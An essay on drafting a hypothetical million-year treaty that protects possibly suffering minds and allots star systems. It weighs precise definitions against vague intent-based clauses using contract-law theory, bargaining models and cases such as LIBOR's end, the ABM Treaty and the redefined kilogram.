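In *Frigaliment v. B.N.S. International Sales* (1960), the contract called for "chicken". The buyer said this meant broilers, the better grade, and the seller said it covered any chicken. The judge found the word vague. Because the buyer had accepted the birds and then sued, it had to prove the narrower meaning, and it lost because it couldn't. The contracts scholar Allan Farnsworth thought the same court might have ruled for the buyer if the buyer had refused the birds and the seller had sued for the price. A tribunal asked in the year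 600,000 whether some strange process "suffers" may also be unable to settle what the word means, and the outcome will then depend on which party has to prove its case.

Several scholars whom Scott and Triantis discuss would put the burden of proof on the party that knows more. If that party stays silent, the court can infer that the facts are unfavorable to it. Under this approach, the Builders would bear the burden, since they know what runs on their own hardware. But proof also costs money, and the article gives an example in which that cost leads a party to break its promise. An agent can keep a promise at a cost of $100 or break it and pay damages of $105, and proving performance would cost $10. If the other side has the burden, it won't sue an agent who performed, so the agent spends only $100 by performing and will do so. If the agent has the burden, performing costs $110, so the agent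 will break the promise and pay damages. The treaty could avoid this by setting the penalty well above the combined cost of compliance and proof. With damages of $120, the agent would perform even if it had the burden.

Parties can make finer adjustments through the standard of proof. Companies often promise to cover their directors' legal costs if the director acted in good faith. Without that condition, the promise would protect dishonest directors too, but with the condition alone, the company could dispute every claim. Many such contracts therefore presume good faith and require the company to disprove it by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than the usual balance of probabilities. The Builders might accept the word "suffers" if the Stewards had to meet a high standard of proof before shutting down minds already running, and the Stewards might accept it if the Builders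 had to meet one before starting anything new.

Wording can shift the burden of proof without mentioning it. Franchise contracts usually require the franchisor's consent before an owner sells the outlet, and say that the franchisor may not "unreasonably" withhold it. They seldom allow the owner to sell "if the sale is reasonable". Both versions set a test of reasonableness, but under the usual one the franchisor only has to show that it refused, and the owner must then show that the refusal was unreasonable. A protection clause on this model would let the Builders run a new kind of mind only with the Stewards' consent, and would forbid the Stewards to withhold it unreasonably.

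### Each party counts its own costs

Scott and Triantis assume that the parties are equally well informed and want the lowest joint cost. Thomas (2023), in *Rational Contract Design*, objects that each side tries to lower its own costs and keeps useful information to itself, even when the two are cooperating to find a better deal. Lawyers also have a professional duty to put their client first.

The difference matters most when the tribunal makes mistakes. If a court wrongly moves a million dollars from one party to the other, their joint wealth is unchanged, so a joint calculation ignores the mistake, though each party certainly won't. Suppose a vague protection clause would save the parties 50 in drafting and cost them 30 in extra disputes, and both expect the tribunal's mistakes to favour the Builders by 100 on balance. With these invented figures, the vague clause has the following effects:

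| | Stewards | Builders | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving in drafting | +25 | +25 | +50 |
| Extra disputes | −15 | −15 | −30 |
| Tribunal's mistakes | −100 | +100 | 0 |
| Net effect | −90 | +110 | +20 |

The vague clause is better for the two sides combined, but the Stewards will oppose it. The traditional reply is that the Builders should compensate the Stewards. If the Builders handed over star systems worth 100, each side would end up 10 ahead. Thomas accepts that a client might tolerate a vague term for a lower fee, but in many business deals the parties settle the price before their lawyers draft the wording, and trades between one clause and another seem to be rare. A mistake that leaves suffering minds running is also a much greater loss to the Stewards than it is a gain to the Builders, and the Stewards may not accept any number of stars as compensation.

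Unlike the joint model, Thomas's account implies that the parties will disagree most about wording when a dispute looks likely and near, because the stakes are then not reduced by low probability or long delay. It also implies that they will argue about who would win a lawsuit as well as what it would cost. A vague term can also cost more to negotiate than a precise one. Thomas imagines a busy consultant who plans to do as little as possible and so wants to promise only "commercially reasonable efforts", while the client wants a list of tasks. If the consultant holds out for the vague wording, the haggling may cost more than copying a suitable list from an old contract. If the client doesn't know the consultant's plans, it may underestimate the risk and give in too easily.

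In corporate acquisitions, a buyer usually reserves the right to withdraw if the target company suffers a "material adverse change" before the deal closes. Choi and Triantis (2010), in *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design*, observe that these vague clauses are among the most heavily negotiated terms apart from price, so the parties can hardly be using them just to save time. In passages that Thomas quotes, they add that vagueness avoids some of the errors drafters make when they try to list everything, and that it lets a party avoid revealing what it knows. A seller who asks for an exception covering the loss of one named customer reveals that this customer may leave. Similarly, Builders who asked for an exemption for one design of mind would reveal to the Stewards what they intended to build.

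Thomas also cites Claire Hill, who argues that the expense and uncertainty of litigation can be useful because they discourage both sides from rushing to court. That seems plausible for companies that want to keep working together. It is less reassuring for the Stewards, because a clause that makes them reluctant to sue protects the Builders whether or not their minds suffer.

Thomas doubts whether anyone can do these calculations at all, because parties would have to predict disputes, and their dates, costs and outcomes, before any of them arose. One survey he cites found that about 9 percent of contracts led to a significant claim or dispute, and fewer than 0.1 percent to formal proceedings. He recommends a short decision tree instead of a full cost comparison. His objection is surely stronger for a treaty whose disputes may be half a million years away, and the figures in this section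 can show only whether each consideration favors precise or vague terms.

### Why a long future makes the terms harder to agree

If each side wants the wording that suits it best, the length of the agreement becomes a problem in itself. The political scientist James Fearon set out the reason in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998). His argument runs roughly as follows:

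1. States that would gain from cooperating can usually do so on several different terms, and they disagree about which terms are best. They must settle this before cooperation can start.
2. Once they have a deal, each could gain in the short run by cheating, and no world government will stop it.
3. What deters cheating is the prospect that the other side will retaliate by ending cooperation. The more a state cares about the future, the more it fears this.
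4. The more a state cares about the future, the more it also gains from better terms, because it will live with them for so long.
5. A state that holds out loses the benefits of cooperation in the meantime, but the other side may give in.

Fearon concludes that a long future makes an agreement easier to enforce and harder to reach. If the Stewards and the Builders had an AI enforcer that both could trust, they might not need premise 3. The enforcer would not affect premise 4, and it could even make the bargaining harder, since neither side could count on a bad deal breaking down soon.

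Fearon models the bargaining as a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to concede. A simplified version shows how the delay grows. Suppose the treaty would produce benefits worth 100 a year, of which 60 go to whichever party gets its preferred wording and 40 to the other, and that neither gets anything until one gives in. Let *r* be the annual rate at which both discount the future, so that a permanent income of 20 a year is worth 20/*r* today. Holding out costs a party the 40 a year it could have by conceding, and winning would bring it an extra 20 a year for ever. In the balanced outcome, each side concedes at a rate λ per year that leaves the other just willing to wait:

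λ × 20/*r* = 40, so λ = 2*r*.

Since either side may concede, the average wait is 1/(2λ), or 1/(4*r*). That is two and a half years at a discount rate of 10 percent a year, and 25 years at 1 percent. A party that cared about the whole life of a million-year treaty might discount at roughly one part in a million a year, which makes the average wait 250,000 years. At every rate, the delay destroys a fifth of the treaty's value as the parties themselves discount it.

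These numbers depend on there being only two possible wordings. In other standard models, the parties can offer any division they like, and they agree at once if they know each other's preferences. A long deadlock therefore requires an obstacle, such as uncertainty about how long the other side can hold out, or a question that the parties can't split. Star systems are easy to divide and to trade for concessions. The definition of suffering is harder to divide, because the Stewards would not regard a definition that covered half the suffering minds as half a success.

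### Whether vagueness breaks the deadlock

A vague clause lets the parties stop holding out and sign. In the simplified contest, holding out is worth no more to either side than the 40 a year it could get by conceding. If they sign a vague clause and each has an even chance of winning before the tribunal, each expects 50 a year minus its share of the cost of disputes. Both do better as long as disputes cost them less than 20 a year in total.

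The Belfast Agreement of 1998, which largely ended thirty years of conflict in Northern Ireland, is a well-known case of deliberate ambiguity. Unionists wanted the Irish Republican Army (IRA) to disarm before its political ally, Sinn Féin, joined the new government, but Sinn Féin would not accept that condition. The Agreement committed all the parties to use "any influence they may have" to achieve disarmament within two years of the referendums that approved it. Unionists could tell their voters that the IRA had to disarm, while Sinn Féin could tell its voters that the party had promised only to use its influence. On the day of the deal, the British prime minister, Tony Blair, gave the Ulster Unionist leader, David Trimble, a letter supporting the stricter reading.

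The wording allowed the parties to sign the Agreement, but they resumed arguing about disarmament almost immediately. They did not form a government until December 1999, and Britain suspended it after about ten weeks because the IRA had not begun to disarm. Further suspensions followed, and the longest, from 2002 to 2007, also had other causes. In September 2005, more than five years after the target date, the international commission overseeing disarmament reported that the IRA had finished disarming.

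The ambiguity postponed the quarrel, which was very valuable because the peace largely held in the meantime. The delay also had serious drawbacks, partly because the Agreement named no tribunal to choose between the two readings. The Stewards and the Builders could appoint one. But if its first ruling on "suffers" would bind them for a million years, they have as much reason to fight over that ruling as over the original wording, and probably over who sits on the tribunal as well. A vague clause eases the deadlock most when the disputed question may never come up, or when the tribunal can revisit its answer. Vagueness does little for the allotment clause, because the parties need to know who owns which star before anyone sets out.

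### What a discount rate does to the drafting

How much the parties will spend on precise wording also depends on how much they care about the future. Thomas points out that legal scholars had compared front-end and back-end costs without expressly discounting the later ones, and that no convention exists for choosing a discount rate. The choice may not matter much over a few years, but over a thousand it almost entirely determines how the two costs compare.

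At 1 percent a year, a cost counts for 1/1.01 as much if it falls a year later. After 1,000 years it counts for 1/1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one part in 21,000. Suppose a precise term would prevent a dispute costing 1 billion. At signing, preventing it is worth:

| Years until the dispute | Value at signing, at 1 percent a year |
|---|---|
| 100 | about 370 million |
| 500 | about 7 million |
| 1,000 | about 48,000 |
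| 2,000 | about 2 |

Under the earlier invented figures, settling the protection clause's answer for one type of mind in advance costs 1,000,000, while leaving it open costs a thousand workshops a combined 60,000 extra a year. If the workshops start asking at once and never stop, then at a 1 percent discount rate their costs are worth about 6 million at signing, so even parties who discount that heavily should settle the answer in the annex. If the type of mind first appears 1,000 years later, those costs are worth about 286 at signing. The annex entry is worth its cost only for minds that first appear within about 180 years of signing. Negotiators who discount at 1 percent would therefore define suffering precisely for the minds they know and their near successors, and use a vague term for the remaining 99.98 percent of the treaty's life.

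Parties who give every year equal weight reach the opposite conclusion. For them, a type of mind that first appears in year 1,000 justifies almost as much drafting as one known at signing, so they would write entries for every type they could foresee, except those due in the agreement's last 17 years. But the harm from wrong entries would also count in full. Caring about the distant future is a good reason to spend heavily before signing, but the money might be better spent on choosing and instructing the tribunal than on more entries.

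The right discount rate depends partly on why the parties discount. They may do so because the treaty could collapse, in which case later disputes would never happen. But a 1 percent chance of collapse each year gives a treaty an average life of about a century, and parties who believed that would not be planning for a million years. If they expect the treaty to last, a 1 percent rate must come from impatience. The Stewards would probably reject impatience as a reason to ignore suffering, since a mind that suffers in year 1,000 suffers as much as one that suffers today.

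The Builders may not share that view, and the difference gives the two sides something to trade. Suppose a strict limit on minds would cost the Builders 1 billion a year from year 1,000 onwards. Discounting at 1 percent a year, they would value the entire cost at less than 5 million when they signed, and might accept the limit in return for a few extra asteroids. The Stewards would get almost everything they wanted for very little. But the Builders alive in year 1,000 would bear the full billion every year, long after the asteroids had been used up, and would have a strong reason to look for a reading of the clause that lets them avoid it.

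## How fixed definitions go out of date

Kaplow's break-even point between rules and standards depends on how often people use a law, but it leaves out the chance that the law will go out of date. Fon and Parisi (2007), in *On the optimal specificity of legal rules*, account for both factors. They treat precision as a matter of degree, from a bare standard to a very detailed rule, and ask how much precision is worth the effort of drafting.

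An earlier working paper by Fon and Parisi, in *Codifications and the Optimal Specificity of Legal Rules*, sets the model out in full. Let *x* be the law's specificity, *N* the number of times courts apply it, and ω the rate at which it goes out of date. Each application has an average value *V* and costs the court *C*, and writing the law costs *F*. Lawmakers choose *x* to maximize

*N* × *V*(*x*, ω) − *F*(*x*) − *N* × *C*(*x*).

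More detail raises *V* and *F* and lowers *C*, for much the same reasons Kaplow gave for rules. Each added detail helps less and costs more to draft than the one before, so lawmakers should stop when the next detail would cost as much to draft as it would gain over all *N* applications.

Fon and Parisi then vary the conditions one at a time:

- If courts apply the law more often, it should be more specific, which matches Kaplow's result.
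- If the law goes out of date faster, it should be less specific.
- If amending the law is harder, it should again be less specific. A European civil code is an example, since changing one article may mean adjusting many others.
- If specialized courts apply the law, it should be more specific.
- If the subject is more complex, the answer can go either way, because complexity makes a law harder both to write and to apply.

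Fon and Parisi's result about obsolescence is close to an assumption. They assume that extra detail is worth less when conditions change quickly, which they take from Ehrlich and Posner's point that change affects detailed laws most. Their result about specialized courts also rests on an assumption, that experts gain more from detail than other judges do. Experts might just as plausibly need less detail, and a tribunal that had studied minds for 100,000 years might need very little.

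Fon and Parisi find that when *N* and ω both rise, the best specificity may go up or down, depending on the sizes of the two effects.

### The evidence from civil codes

As evidence, Fon and Parisi count the provisions that several civil codes devote to each area of law. Tort law, which covers liability for accidents and other wrongs, has the most striking figures:

| | Property | Contracts and sales | Torts | Agency |
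|---|---|---|---|---|
| French code, 1804 | 194 | 387 | 5 | 26 |
| Italian code, 1865 | 278 | 275 | 5 | 26 |
| German code, 1900 | 442 | 273 | 30 | 17 |
| Israeli draft, 2004 | 232 | 385 | 54 | 14 |
| European draft, 2004 | not covered | 267 | 62 | 48 |

The Roman emperor Justinian's compilation of 533 had many tort provisions, each for a particular kind of injury. Fon and Parisi suggest that the industrial revolution made such lists useless by creating new kinds of accident, so nineteenth-century drafters wrote a few general principles instead. Accidents have since become more predictable, and recent drafts are more detailed. Fon and Parisi give a similar explanation for why the French chapter on property is short. Feudal ownership had just collapsed, and nobody knew what would replace it.

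The tort figures fit the theory, but the explanations came after the counts, and a count of provisions is a crude measure of detail. The figures for agency, the law on acting for others, fit less well. Fon and Parisi say that agency rules multiplied as commerce became more stable, yet the Israeli draft has fewer agency rules than the French code of two centuries earlier. Their account of property also changes, since they say it was unsettled in 1804 but later list it among the stable areas of nineteenth-century law.

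### How long a definition keeps paying

The model shows whether specificity should increase or decrease, but not when. A simple extension can provide dates, though its numbers are invented and only illustrative.

Suppose that a fixed definition saves *s* in every dispute, compared with an intent-based clause, because the tribunal has less to decide. Each year there is a chance λ, the obsolescence rate, that the definition stops fitting its purpose. From then on every dispute ends in a misfit, which costs *L*. The chance that the definition has failed by year *t* is 1 − e^(−λ*t*), so a dispute in that year brings an expected gain of

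*s* − *L* × (1 − e^(−λ*t*)).

The gain reaches zero, and the definition stops paying, when

*t* = −ln(1 − *s*/*L*)/λ.

If a misfit costs ten times what the definition saves, *s*/*L* is 0.1. The definition then stops paying after about 105 years if λ is one in a thousand, and after about 105,000 years if λ is one in a million. Other ratios give very different answers:

| Saving as a share of the cost of a misfit | λ = 1/1,000 | λ = 1/1,000,000 |
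|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 693 years | about 693,000 years |
| 0.1 | about 105 years | about 105,000 years |
| 0.01 | about 10 years | about 10,000 years |
| 0.001 | about 1 year | about 1,000 years |

The number of disputes doesn't appear in the formula because doubling the disputes in a given year would double both the savings and the losses. Heavy use therefore doesn't justify keeping a definition that has probably become obsolete. With a ratio of 0.1, a definition would need an obsolescence rate below about one in 9.5 million a year to remain worthwhile throughout a million-year treaty.

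At year 105, there is a 90 percent chance that the definition still fits, but the expected loss from the 10 percent chance that it doesn't is large enough to cancel the saving from using it. If the parties keep using it after that, its expected losses will have used up all its earlier savings by about year 215. Parties who could see whether the definition had failed would do better to keep it until it did, which would take a thousand years on average.

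The two clauses in the running example differ in the ratio of *s* to *L*. If the allotment clause gives a stray asteroid to the wrong party, the mistake may cost less than a lawsuit over the asteroid would have. In that case *s* is greater than *L*, and the definition remains worth using forever, however badly it fits. For the protection clause, the Stewards might put the cost of a misfit at a thousand times any saving in legal fees. Even a definition with a one-in-a-million chance of failing each year would then stop being worth using after a thousand years.

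These results depend on several assumptions:

- The chance of failure is the same every year.
- The definition works perfectly until it fails, and afterwards gives the wrong result in every dispute.
- A tribunal applying the intent-based clause always reaches the right result.
- The parties give later losses the same weight as earlier ones.
- The cost of drafting the definition is already in the past.

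The assumption about the tribunal favors the intent-based clause. If the tribunal got 10 percent of disputes wrong, at the same cost *L*, the definition would remain the better choice for about 223 years instead of 105.

### What changes if the parties can revise it

The number of disputes matters again once the parties can replace a definition. Suppose that each review costs *R*, takes place every *T* years, and always produces a definition that fits. With *m* disputes a year, the calculation goes as follows:

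1. The chance that a definition has failed rises from zero just after a review to about λ*T* just before the next. It averages about λ*T*/2, so misfits cost about *mL*λ*T*/2 a year.
2. Reviews cost *R*/*T* a year.
3. The sum of the two costs is lowest when *T* = √(2*R*/(*mL*λ)), and it is then √(2*mRL*λ) a year.
4. The definition saves *ms* a year, which exceeds that sum when *m* > 2*RL*λ/*s*².

Let *R* be 1,000,000, *L* 100, *s* 10 and λ 0.001. The threshold is then 2,000 disputes a year:

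| Disputes a year | Best interval between reviews | Saved by the definition, a year | Cost of misfits and reviews, a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 200 years | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| 2,000 | 100 years | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 8,000 | 50 years | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The approximation in the first step slightly overstates the misfits, and an exact calculation puts the threshold at about 1,930 disputes a year. If λ were one in a million, two a year would be enough. Maintaining a definition is worthwhile only if it is used often enough, so the parties would do better to leave rare questions to the tribunal.

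In this calculation the parties review the definition on a schedule, without knowing whether it has failed. If they could spot a failure at once and paid for a review only then, reviews would cost an average of *R*λ, or 1,000, a year, and there would be no misfits to pay for. The threshold would fall to 100 disputes a year, so the parties should be willing to spend heavily on noticing failures. That may be hard with a definition of suffering, which could fail precisely by missing suffering that nobody notices.

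The cost *R* also includes whatever a party demands for agreeing to the change. A party that profits from an outdated definition can refuse to change it or demand star systems in exchange. If it refuses or demands too much, the definition is permanent in practice.

Lawmakers who expect better information can also wait before writing a law. *The Value of Waiting in Lawmaking* treats a new law as an investment that has uncertain benefits and cannot be fully undone. Delay gives up some early benefits but may avoid a serious mistake. Obidzinski and Deffains (2006), in *Real Options Theory for Law Makers*, find that waiting is worth more when the planned law is more precise. The Stewards and the Builders might therefore sign the allotment clause at once and spend another century on the annex about suffering. But the Builders could make a great many minds in that century, and the wait would not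 help the annex account for discoveries made in the year 400,000.

### What it means for a definition to fail

The calculations treat failure as a single event with a known probability. Salvador (2026), in *A First Approach to Legal Obsolescence in an Age of Technological Change*, reviews 62 works in which lawyers called a law obsolete, and finds that most of the authors never defined the word. He defines a law as obsolete when changed circumstances have made its assumptions false, and so made it less likely to do more good than harm.

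Salvador describes four ways a law can go out of date. People may stop obeying it, or obeying it may no longer achieve its aim. The aim may also lose its point. An 1872 California law conclusively presumed that a husband who lived with his wife and was not impotent was the father of her children, apparently to spare courts from guessing about paternity. DNA tests have since removed most of the need to guess. Finally, the law may start to do damage, as the old doctrine that a landowner owned the air "up to the heavens" would have done once there were aeroplanes.

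An obsolete law can also go unused for decades and then be enforced again. Salvador cites the Canadian crime of blasphemous libel, under which a court convicted an editor and a publisher in 1977, more than fifty years after the previous conviction. A million-year treaty could accumulate many forgotten definitions, and either party might revive one when it became useful.

This suggests looking for the assumptions a definition depends on, though it doesn't give a value for λ. Drafters in the following cases relied on quite different assumptions.

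### The end of LIBOR

Until recently, much of the world's finance depended on the London Interbank Offered Rate, or LIBOR, a daily estimate of what large banks paid to borrow from one another without collateral. A company's loan might charge LIBOR plus two percentage points, so the interest would follow the market without renegotiation. According to the Federal Reserve's *Regulations Implementing the Adjustable Interest Rate (LIBOR) Act* (2023), LIBOR was the benchmark for more than $200 trillion in contracts.

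After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, banks largely stopped borrowing in this way. The banks that supplied the estimates for LIBOR had few real transactions to base them on, and investigators found that some banks had manipulated the rate. Regulators tried to repair LIBOR and then arranged to end it. The remaining bank panels for the dollar rates were due to stop after June 30, 2023.

Many contracts would outlive the rate they used. The Alternative Reference Rates Committee, a group of private firms convened by the Federal Reserve, estimated in its *LIBOR Legacy Playbook* (2022) that dollar LIBOR contracts totaled $223 trillion at the end of 2020, of which $74 trillion would mature after the rate ended. More than 90 percent of that $74 trillion was in derivatives, and most parties to those could adopt a replacement rate by signing up to a common protocol. About $5 trillion was in loans,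 bonds and similar products, which had no such protocol.

Some of these contracts did say what to do if LIBOR was unavailable. They told the parties to use the last published figure, or to ask banks for quotes on a kind of lending that had largely stopped. Those instructions might have worked for an interruption of a few days, but using the last published figure for the remaining years of a bond would have turned a floating rate into a fixed one. Amending American bonds was also difficult, because it typically required the consent of every holder.

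Congress responded with the LIBOR Act of March 2022. A contract that named a clear and workable replacement kept it. If a contract had no such replacement, and nobody with the power to choose one did so, the Act substituted a rate selected by the Federal Reserve. This rate is the cost of borrowing overnight against US government bonds, plus an adjustment for the difference from LIBOR. The Act also barred lawsuits over the switch. Bloomberg Law's *Fed Clears Hurdle for Up to $16 Trillion in Legacy Libor Deals* (2022) indicates the scale of the sums involved.

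Britain's regulator had LIBOR's administrator keep publishing certain sterling and yen rates under the LIBOR name, but calculated by a formula. The regulator stated that these figures no longer represented the market. Contracts that referred to LIBOR kept working even though the original rates no longer existed.

In both countries, an authority with power over all the parties repaired the contracts. The Stewards and the Builders have no such authority above them, so they would need to write the replacement into the treaty at signing. The contracts that handled the end of LIBOR most easily had done this by naming a specific rate that didn't depend on LIBOR.

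### Rents in silver and rents in corn

A unit can stay in use while its value falls. In 1576, an English law required colleges to set a third of the rent on their leases in grain. The tenant could deliver the grain or pay its current price at the nearest market. The other two-thirds remained a fixed sum of money.

Two centuries later, Adam Smith compared the two parts in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). Citing the jurist William Blackstone, he reported that the corn part had risen from half the value of the money part to nearly double it. The fixed sum therefore bought only about a quarter as much corn as before.

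Setting the rent in ounces of pure silver would have made little difference here. It would have protected the landlord if the government reduced the silver in its coins, as governments often did, but Smith pointed out that English coins had kept nearly the same silver content over the period. The rent lost value because silver itself did, and a more exact definition of the money would have fixed the amount of silver, not what it could buy.

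The loss was also gradual, unlike the sudden failure in the calculation above. The fixed sum lost only a little of its value in its first decades, and no year stood out as the one in which it failed. If it kept losing three-quarters of its value about every 190 years, it would be worth about a millionth of its original value after 1,900 years.

Corn was a better proxy than silver for the steady standard of living the colleges wanted, but Smith thought this was true only over long periods. From year to year, silver was steadier because the price of corn varied with the harvest. Parties who tested a proxy for twenty years before signing a treaty might therefore choose silver. Corn would eventually have failed as a proxy too, because modern farming has made grain far cheaper relative to wages.

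An allotment clause that divided resources by value would have the same problem, whatever unit it used. A clause that lists specific stars avoids this problem, if the parties want those stars rather than a constant share of wealth.

### Lasers and the ABM Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. Article II defined an ABM system as one for countering such missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. According to the nuclear-security organization NTI, Article V banned developing, testing or deploying systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land vehicles. The drafters knew that the technology might change, so in a note called Agreed Statement D, the two sides agreed to discuss specific limits if systems using "other physical principles" appeared.

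In the 1980s, President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative raised the prospect of lasers and particle beams in space. Harbour writes in *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative* that the national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, announced on television on October 6, 1985, that the ABM Treaty allowed the United States to develop and test such systems. The next day, the arms control adviser Paul Nitze pointed out in *Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President and Secretary of State* that the government had until then told Congress and its allies the opposite, that Article V applied to devices that could replace the listed components, whatever physics they used.

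Supporters of the new reading had two main arguments. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Accords Are No Bar to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative* argued that Article II covered only the technologies of 1972. *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, a document of May 1987, adds that Agreed Statement D would be superfluous if Article II already covered future devices. Defenders of the older reading could answer that "currently" marked the list as a description of the systems of the day. On their view, Agreed Statement D was still needed because the treaty allowed each side a few fixed defences on land, and the statement stopped either side from deploying lasers there before they had agreed on limits.

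In the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the later negotiations, an American official describes the Soviet position as permitting the systems defined in Article II, within limits, and prohibiting all others. Some Americans also treated Article II as a closed list, but they concluded that anything not on it was allowed.

No tribunal settled the question. The Reagan administration maintained that the broad reading was correct but said it would keep its programme within the narrow one. The Clinton administration returned to the narrow reading in 1993, and the United States left the treaty in 2002.

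The annex to the protection clause has the same gap. It currently lets the Builders run any new kind of mind that lacks the listed activity pattern. If the annex instead listed permitted minds, the Builders could not run such a mind until the Stewards agreed to add it. Both fixed definitions go out of date, but their mistakes harm different parties. The Stewards would much prefer a list of permitted minds, and the Builders would presumably want more stars in return.

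### Stars that drift apart

The allotment clause can go out of date because stars move, though its reference to definite objects makes it look safer than the protection clause. Stars near the Sun typically move at about 30 kilometres a second relative to one another, or about one ten-thousandth of the speed of light. Two neighbours moving apart at that speed will be roughly 100 light-years apart after a million years. In about 36,000 years, a faint star called Ross 248 will probably be nearer to the Sun than Proxima Centauri, which is now the nearest star.

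Suppose the parties drew a border instead of attaching a catalogue, and gave the Builders every star within 50 light-years of the Sun. The longest straight path across that sphere is 100 light-years, so any star moving at 30 kilometres a second relative to the Sun would leave it within a million years, and others would drift in. The border and a list of the stars inside it would give the Builders the same stars on the day of signing, but the two sets would have very few stars in common a million years later.

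Both versions would still give clear answers, so a tribunal might see nothing wrong with either. Whether one had failed depends on what the parties wanted. With a list, the Builders keep what they have built, but their stars end up scattered among the Stewards' stars. With a border, each party keeps a compact territory it can defend, but has to hand over inhabited systems as they drift out of it. The Builders would have little reason to build anything lasting around a star that was due to leave, and some reason to strip it first.

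For a bargain about resources, the list seems better. But a catalogue that identifies a star by its position must also give a date and the star's motion. An error of a tenth of a kilometre a second in the motion would put the predicted position off by about a third of a light-year after a million years. The parties would need to keep tracking the stars so that the tribunal could match each entry to an object in the sky. Drift could also disrupt terms that the drafters thought had nothing to do with position. If the Stewards inspected Builder workshops from a neighbouring system, that system might eventually drift 100 light-years away, and a report of a violation would take a century to arrive.

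This is the easiest to foresee of the changes described here. Astronomers can measure the motions before anyone signs, so the parties could choose between the list and the border knowing roughly what would result from each.

### How fast languages replace their words

Nobody has measured how fast most definitions go out of date, but linguists have estimated a related rate, how often speakers replace the word for a meaning with an unrelated one. *Frequency of Word-Use Predicts Rates of Lexical Evolution Throughout Indo-European History* (Pagel, Atkinson and Meade, 2007) compared the words for 200 basic meanings, such as "two", "tail" and "dirty", in 87 Indo-European languages, and used the languages' family tree to estimate the replacement rate for each meaning.

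Speakers replaced the word for "dirty" about nine times in 10,000 years but hardly ever replaced the word for "two". The time it took for a word to have an even chance of being replaced ranged from about 750 years to more than 10,000. Speakers replaced the words they used often more slowly, and frequency of use accounted for about half of the variation in replacement rates.

A rate of nine in 10,000 years corresponds to a λ of 0.0009 in the earlier formula. With *s*/*L* at 0.1, a definition failing at that rate would stop being worthwhile after about 117 years. At one in 10,000 years, it would remain worthwhile for about 1,050 years. Even at this slower rate, a word's chance of surviving a million years is about e⁻¹⁰⁰, which is effectively zero.

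These figures don't measure change of meaning, which is the greater danger to a treaty. A tribunal can look up a word that has fallen out of use, but it may not think to look up a familiar word whose meaning has changed. In the King James Bible, "suffer the little children to come unto me" means "let the little children come to me", but a reader who knows only the modern sense of "suffer" could misread it without noticing. Pagel and his colleagues also studied spoken languages that each generation learned afresh. Words might change much more slowly in a society that stored its dictionaries and consulted long-lived minds.

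### Definitions that last longer

Scientists have replaced some fragile definitions with durable ones. From 1889, the kilogram was the mass of a platinum-iridium cylinder kept in a vault near Paris. Over the following century, scientists compared the cylinder with its official copies and found their masses had drifted apart by around 50 micrograms. They couldn't say the original had become lighter, because its mass was exactly one kilogram by definition.

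In November 2018, the member states of the international measurement system voted to abandon the cylinder, and the change took effect in May 2019. The new definition fixes the value of the Planck constant, a quantity from quantum physics, at exactly 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. A laboratory can then find an object's mass in kilograms with a Kibble balance, which compares the object's weight with an electromagnetic force. Fire, theft and wear can't alter the definition, and as far as physicists can tell, the constant is the same everywhere and at all times.

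The old definition of the kilogram lasted for 130 years, and its replacement took decades of work. Scientists chose the number in the new definition so that the new kilogram would match the old one as closely as they could measure, and everyday weighing went on as before. This was possible because everyone agreed that the kilogram was meant to be a mass that stayed the same, and the cylinder was only a means of providing one.

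The drafters of a treaty can borrow part of the method by tying each definition to whatever is least likely to change. They can identify stars by their physical properties and motions instead of by constellations, which are patterns seen from Earth that will slowly disappear. They can also define a weapon by what it does instead of by its parts, an approach that many writers in Salvador's review discuss as technology-neutral drafting. The ABM Treaty's drafters partly did this when they defined a system by its task of countering missiles, but they then added a list of components.

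The protection clause shows the limit of this method. Its fixed version forbids a certain pattern of activity from lasting longer than one second. Since 1967, scientists have defined the second by the radiation of caesium atoms, so the unit should hold for as long as anyone needs it. But a mind that ran a thousand times faster than a human one could suffer the equivalent of nearly 17 minutes of pain in that second without breaking the treaty. The parties could count steps of computation instead, but that rule wouldn't cover a mind that didn't work in steps. Physicists could replace the cylinder with the Planck constant because a known law connects the constant to mass, but nobody has found a law that connects any measurable quantity to suffering.

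## What an intent-based clause holds constant

If no measurement reliably tracks suffering, the parties can tell the tribunal to follow the signatories' intent instead. That instruction could mean following what the signatories understood by their words when they signed, or what they were trying to achieve. Some tribunals might take it to mean whatever the tribunals themselves now think the promise should require.

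Suppose that in the year 400,000 the Builders link ten thousand machines, scattered around a star, into one mind. Signals take hours to cross it, so a thought takes weeks. Sometimes the mind enters a state that it spends a century trying to escape, giving up most of its other goals in the attempt. The signatories knew only compact, fast minds and believed that nothing could feel unless its parts exchanged signals within about a second. Researchers have since found good evidence that speed makes no difference, and that this state is as bad for the slow mind as severe pain is for a person.

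A tribunal that applied the signatories' understanding at signing would allow the slow mind, because they would have said confidently that it felt nothing. A tribunal that applied their purpose would forbid it, because they wanted to prevent suffering and, as far as anyone can tell, the slow mind suffers. A tribunal that applied its own present values could go either way. If its members had come to believe that suffering is acceptable when it leads to discoveries, and the slow mind did its best research while trying to escape, they would allow it even though they agreed that it suffers.

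### Aims and beliefs

Kaplow's choice between original and present understandings leaves out a possibility, because an understanding combines an aim, such as preventing suffering, with beliefs about the world, such as which minds can suffer. A tribunal can take the aim from one date and the beliefs from another:

| What the tribunal applies | Whose aim | Whose beliefs about minds | Ruling on the slow mind |
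|---|---|---|---|
| The signatories' understanding at signing | The signatories' | The signatories' | Allowed |
| The signatories' purpose | The signatories' | The best available now | Forbidden |
| The tribunal's present values | The tribunal's | The best available now | Allowed, if the tribunal excuses useful suffering |

Only the tribunal in the middle row applies an intent-based clause, because it keeps the signatories' aim but not their beliefs. If it kept their beliefs too, the clause would become outdated just as the annex does. If it replaced their aim with its own, their intent would no longer affect the result.

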